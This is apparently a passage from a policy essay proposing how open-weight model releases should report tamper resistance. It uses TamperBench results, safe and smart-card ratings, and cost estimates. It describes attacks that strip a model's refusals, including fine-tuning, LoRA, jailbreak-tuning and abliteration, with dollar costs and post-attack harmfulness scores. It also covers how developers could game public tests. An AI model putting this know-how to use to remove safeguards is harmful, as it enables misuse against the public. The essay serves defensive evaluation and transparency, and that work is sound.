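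Meta also published two compressed versions of the model. It reports that compression reduced their accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 percent on average across 15 benchmarks, but the card has no similar comparison for refusals. Compression can impair safety, so an entry should name the exact files the testers used.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of a much larger model with 816 billion parameters in October. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the earlier closed version, has a section on keeping the weights secure, but that protection no longer applies once the weights are public. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which cites the news site SiliconANGLE, Meta gave the open version additional safety training for use outside the company's controls.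 A tamper resistance figure would be especially useful here because the value of that training depends on how much tampering it withstands.

Official EU and US guidance doesn't require a tamper-resistance figure or set a standard way to report one, though developers could add one. The documentation form in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has fields for a model's design, distribution, uses, training data, computing and energy, but none for tamper resistance. DeepSeek's model card uses many of the same headings, which suggests that a new field in the form could change what developers publish. The code's separate safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risks. Developers who sign it commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and to a safety report that could include a resistance figure,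 but the chapter prescribes no unit or format for one. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, and Meta refused to sign the code. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is voluntary and recommends practices but provides no form.

### How safes and smart cards get their ratings

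Underwriters Laboratories, the company behind the TL-15 safe rating, has its testers study the manufacturer's drawings before they attack a safe. They count only the time they spend using tools. The test ends when they open the door, cut a hole of a specified size, or run out of time. A TL-30 rating doubles the time and adds tools such as power saws, and higher ratings add cutting torches.

A developer can copy several of these practices by naming the tools, fixing the budget, defining success in advance and giving the testers full knowledge of the design. A rating in minutes is less useful for a model than for a safe. Fifteen minutes matters to the owner of a safe because an alarm may bring the police by then, but someone fine-tuning a model at home has no such deadline, and fifteen more minutes of computing adds less than a dollar to the bill.

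Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access, and equipment it requires. The table applies the general version of this scale to an ordinary fine-tuning attack on a model with eight billion parameters.

| Factor | The attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day | 0 |
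| Expertise | Proficient, not expert | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |

The total is 3. A product earns no resistance rating if an attack worth fewer than 10 points defeats it. Even if the evaluators treated a rented GPU as specialised equipment, worth 4 points, the total would be 7. An attack that took an expert between two weeks and a month would reach 10.

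Access will always score zero for an open-weight model, and so will knowledge if the developer has published how the safeguard works. Only time, expertise and equipment can then raise the score. Reporting these three separately is useful because the cost of computing doesn't show whether the attack needs a specialist. Their total is less useful because the standard's points were chosen with conventional products in mind, and nobody has tested whether a month of work deters someone attacking a language model as much as the scale assumes.

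Smart card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Developers of open-weight models should do the same, since an attack may take hundreds of trial runs to find but only one to repeat.

### The fields and a worked example

The table lists the fields of an entry and fills them in for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the TamperBench results that Hossain and colleagues published. A dash marks anything they didn't report.

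| Field | What to state | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tested | Exact model files; refusals or missing knowledge | Refusals |
| Attack classes | Classes tried; known classes left out | Six harmful and two harmless fine-tuning attacks; one embedding attack; no abliteration or pruning |
| Search effort | Configurations per attack; repeats of each | 40 for each fine-tuning attack, one for the embedding attack; repeats: — |
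| Budget | Limits for each run and for the whole search | 1,024 steps and 1,350 examples per fine-tuning run; GPU-hours: — |
| Harmfulness before and after | Requests, judge and highest score | StrongREJECT with GPT-4o-mini; before: in a chart only; after: 0.88 |
| Retained ability | Test, capability limit, scores before and after | MMLU-Pro; about 45% before, at least 90% of that after |
| Removal cost | GPU-hours and chip, rental price, data, labour, failed runs | — |
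| Dangerous ability after removal | Score on a test of dangerous knowledge or skills | — |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error; variation between runs | — |
| Tester | Who ran, reviewed and paid for the tests | Researchers at universities and non-profits, none at Meta; computing from the Center for AI Safety |
| Date and retest rule | Date of the last new attack; next review; what would invalidate the figure | Published in 2026; retest rule: — |

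The entry lists the attacker and the budget before the scores because readers need both to interpret a score. Developers should also label each empty cell "not measured", "no successful attack found within the budget" or "measured but withheld", because a reader who sees only a blank may assume the most flattering of these.

The completed fields show that people outside Meta removed most of the model's refusals without greatly reducing its general ability. They don't show what the removal cost, what the altered model could then do, or how much the result would vary if someone repeated the work. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to compare attacks and defences, and even a thorough academic benchmark like this doesn't produce everything a release document needs.

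Readers can estimate part of the cost themselves. The embedding attack had only mild effects on models of this size, so the score of 0.88 almost certainly came from fine-tuning. No fine-tuning run exceeded 1,024 steps, and by the earlier estimate a run of that length costs about $3.40 at $3 an hour. The entry could therefore give a computing cost for removal of at most about $3.40, excluding data, labour and the search. Searching all eight fine-tuning attacks would have cost up to about $1,080.

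Dangerous ability would be harder to fill in from the published results. When the altered model complied, the judge rated its answers 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness, averaged over the malicious attacks, but didn't check whether they were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues' result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama isn't suitable either, because it came from a different attack and describes a different altered model. The simplest solution is to run WMDP, which the TamperBench software already includes, on the version that scored 0.88.

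The missing repeats affect the main score too. If testers grade hundreds of altered models and report the highest result, they will tend to pick a model that was lucky in training or grading. An attacker benefits from luck in training because they can keep that model, but the judge's mistakes in grading don't make its answers more useful. Testers can separate the two by grading the highest-scoring model again on new requests, then repeating its configuration with several random seeds.

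The score before tampering is also worth reporting as a number, because the released model may already reply to some harmful requests instead of refusing. Hossain and colleagues read ten of the original model's answers to harmful requests and found three refusals and seven replies. After LoRA fine-tuning, all ten were direct replies. Ten answers is a very small sample, and a reply can still be safe.

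### Three statements rewritten

An entry is more accurate if it describes the attacks that were tried and their results. A developer that ran 60 attacks could write, "In 60 runs of full fine-tuning, each lasting 5,000 steps with 16 examples per step, harmfulness never rose above 0.3. We did not test LoRA, pruning or abliteration, and other attacks may succeed in fewer steps." This is longer and less impressive than "The model resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning," but it will still be true after somebody finds a better attack. The shorter version presents a limited set of failed attacks as a property of the model.

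A fair entry states how strong the attack was. For Qwen3-8B with the Booster defence, "After a fine-tuning attack, harmfulness was only 0.07" would be true but would leave out that the attack was weak. A fair version would be: "After at most 64 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on data that was 2 percent harmful, harmfulness was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. After a full-strength LoRA attack, it was at least 0.82." A business that customises models can use the first result, and someone worried about deliberate misuse can use the second.

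"Removing the safeguards costs $27" understates the cost if the testers needed fifty attempts to find an attack that worked. The entry could instead say: "The cheapest successful attack used 9 H100-hours, or $27 at the October 2026 price of $3 an hour. Finding it took 49 failed runs, which cost another $1,323. Neither sum includes data or labour, and a cheaper attack may exist." The developer should also say whether anyone has already published a copy of the model with the safeguards removed.

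### Who should run the tests

The developer has to run the first tests, because nobody else has the weights early enough to affect the decision to release them. But developers have repeatedly overestimated their own safeguards, so a second party should repeat the tests before release. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer gives a small group access before publishing the weights. Staged deployment would give outside testers time to find a failure while the developer can still fix it.

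An evaluation may be described as "externally reviewed" even if the reviewer ran no attacks. For gpt-oss, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and results but did not fine-tune the model. It initially received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on a different model, o4-mini. METR's review improved the tests, but reviewing documents can't reveal an attack that only hands-on work would discover. The entry should therefore list those who ran attacks separately from those who only reviewed the work. It should also state who paid and whether the developer could stop or edit the publication, as OpenAI could with METR's account.

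After release, anyone can test the model. A permissive licence, such as DeepSeek V4's MIT licence or Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence, makes this easier. However, Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to interfere with good-faith safety researchers, and even create legal or technical obstacles for them. A developer that wants people to believe its figure should include that promise in the entry.

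### How a reader can check the figure

Without running anything, a reader can estimate how long an attack should take from the number of steps, the batch size, the text length and the model's size. TamperBench's longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model, for example, comes to a little over one H100-hour. If a developer reports that removing safeguards with such a run took 100 H100-hours, the reader should ask why the figure is so much higher. It may include failed runs, or the testers may have used their processors very inefficiently.

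Readers can also compare the model's ability before and after the developer added the safeguard, to see whether it works partly by damaging the model. A published fingerprint of the weights would confirm that the testers used the same files that people download. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

The surest check is to repeat the attack. If a developer reports that $30 of computing removes the refusals, a tester who has the configuration can check that removal cost for about $30. One successful run is enough to confirm the figure. If a run fails, the figure may still be right, because some attacks work only with certain random seeds.

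A claim that safeguards resist removal is much harder to check. Repeating the developer's 60 failed attacks shows only that the developer reported them correctly. To challenge the claim, a tester has to try different attacks.

Publishing every detail of a successful attack would help attackers as well as readers. For ordinary models this adds little risk, since the standard attacks are already public. If a developer discovers a cheap new attack on a very capable model, it could publish the attack's class, cost and result, and give the configuration only to qualified testers. It could also publish a fingerprint of the configuration file so that testers can confirm they received the attack that produced the published result.

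### Safeguards built to pass a test

Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests could encourage developers to game their evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test could also be gamed if its contents are public. TamperBench's attacks and the range of settings it searches are public, so a developer could train a model against those attacks until it scored well, without making it any harder to alter in other ways.

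A developer can publish misleading evidence of tamper resistance in good faith. To confirm that their code worked, Hossain and colleagues first checked most of the defences they had implemented against a single attack. Booster cut the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B after LoRA fine-tuning from 0.18 to 0.03, and CTRL cut that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.58 to 0.37. Neither defence gave much protection in the full searches, which used other models. A developer that stopped after the first checks could have published them as proof of tamper resistance.

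Undisclosed attacks make the test harder to game. An outside tester could run the public attacks and a private set of similar strength, then publish both scores. If harmfulness reaches 0.2 under the public attacks and 0.8 under the private ones, the safeguard probably depends on features of the public test. Readers can't repeat the private attacks, but testers could publish each private set after a year or so and replace it. This would let readers check old results while keeping the current test unpredictable.

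Developers should register the attacks, budget, harmfulness level and capability limit before testing starts. Otherwise, the developer of a model with Booster could run both the weak and the full attack and report only the weak one. METR makes a similar proposal for OpenAI's risk thresholds. It would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could update the thresholds regularly if they show the changes to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

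Comparing models also requires a minimum set of attacks that every developer runs. The research so far suggests including:

- full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, with a search over step sizes and lengths;
- jailbreak-tuning, usually the most effective attack in TamperBench;
- fine-tuning on harmless data, to measure accidental damage;
- abliteration, which has defeated safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning;
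- for filtered models, training on the missing subject and supplying documents about it in the prompt.

We have little evidence about which settings within these attacks matter most. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials for each of three versions of a LoRA attack. Allowing two more training algorithms made the attack no stronger, while raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. This result is a reason to spend a limited budget on more data before more algorithms, but it comes from a single model. Whatever the set contains, testers should treat it as a minimum, or developers will start building safeguards against only those five attacks.

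### The cost for small developers

A large developer can easily afford the computing. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so the eight fine-tuning searches that cost up to $1,080 on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $5,700. Memory is the harder requirement. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up more than 1.6 terabytes, which would fill over twenty H100s before training starts.

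A small developer could find the same tests expensive. The Allen Institute for AI used an estimated $1,500 of computing to teach Tulu 3 to follow instructions. Eight full searches would add about 70 percent to that, not counting staff time and the tests after each run.

The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the developer claims. A developer that doesn't claim any tamper resistance could run one standard attack, stop at the first success and report its cost as an upper bound. For most small models this should cost a few dollars. The developer could even skip the attack and write: "We have not tested tamper resistance. Readers should assume that the refusals can be removed cheaply." Only a developer that claims unusual resistance would need to do the full search, and it presumably benefits from making that claim.

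A company that adapts another developer's model could refer to that developer's entry. An attacker who wants an unrestricted model can usually start from the original weights, so weaker refusals in the adapted version won't help that attacker much. The company should still check whether its own training has weakened the refusals, because this affects ordinary users. If it has taught the model more biology or hacking, it also needs to measure the model's dangerous capabilities again, because the original entry no longer covers them.

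Cheap tests don't adequately measure dangerous ability in a very capable model, because doing so may require specialists and unpublished questions. Exempting small developers would be a poor way to spare them that expense, since a company's size doesn't determine how capable or harmful its model is. Scores on inexpensive public tests such as WMDP are a better guide to which models need the expensive assessment.

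Reputation may be a bigger obstacle than money. A developer that publishes a post-attack score of 0.88 looks worse than competitors that publish nothing, even if their models would score the same. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, and companies probably have limited incentives to publish weak results too. Outside testers can reduce this disadvantage by running the minimum set on every widely used model, whether or not its developer takes part. Hossain and colleagues have done much of this for 21 models, so a small developer whose model is among them could copy the published results into its entry and measure only what is missing.
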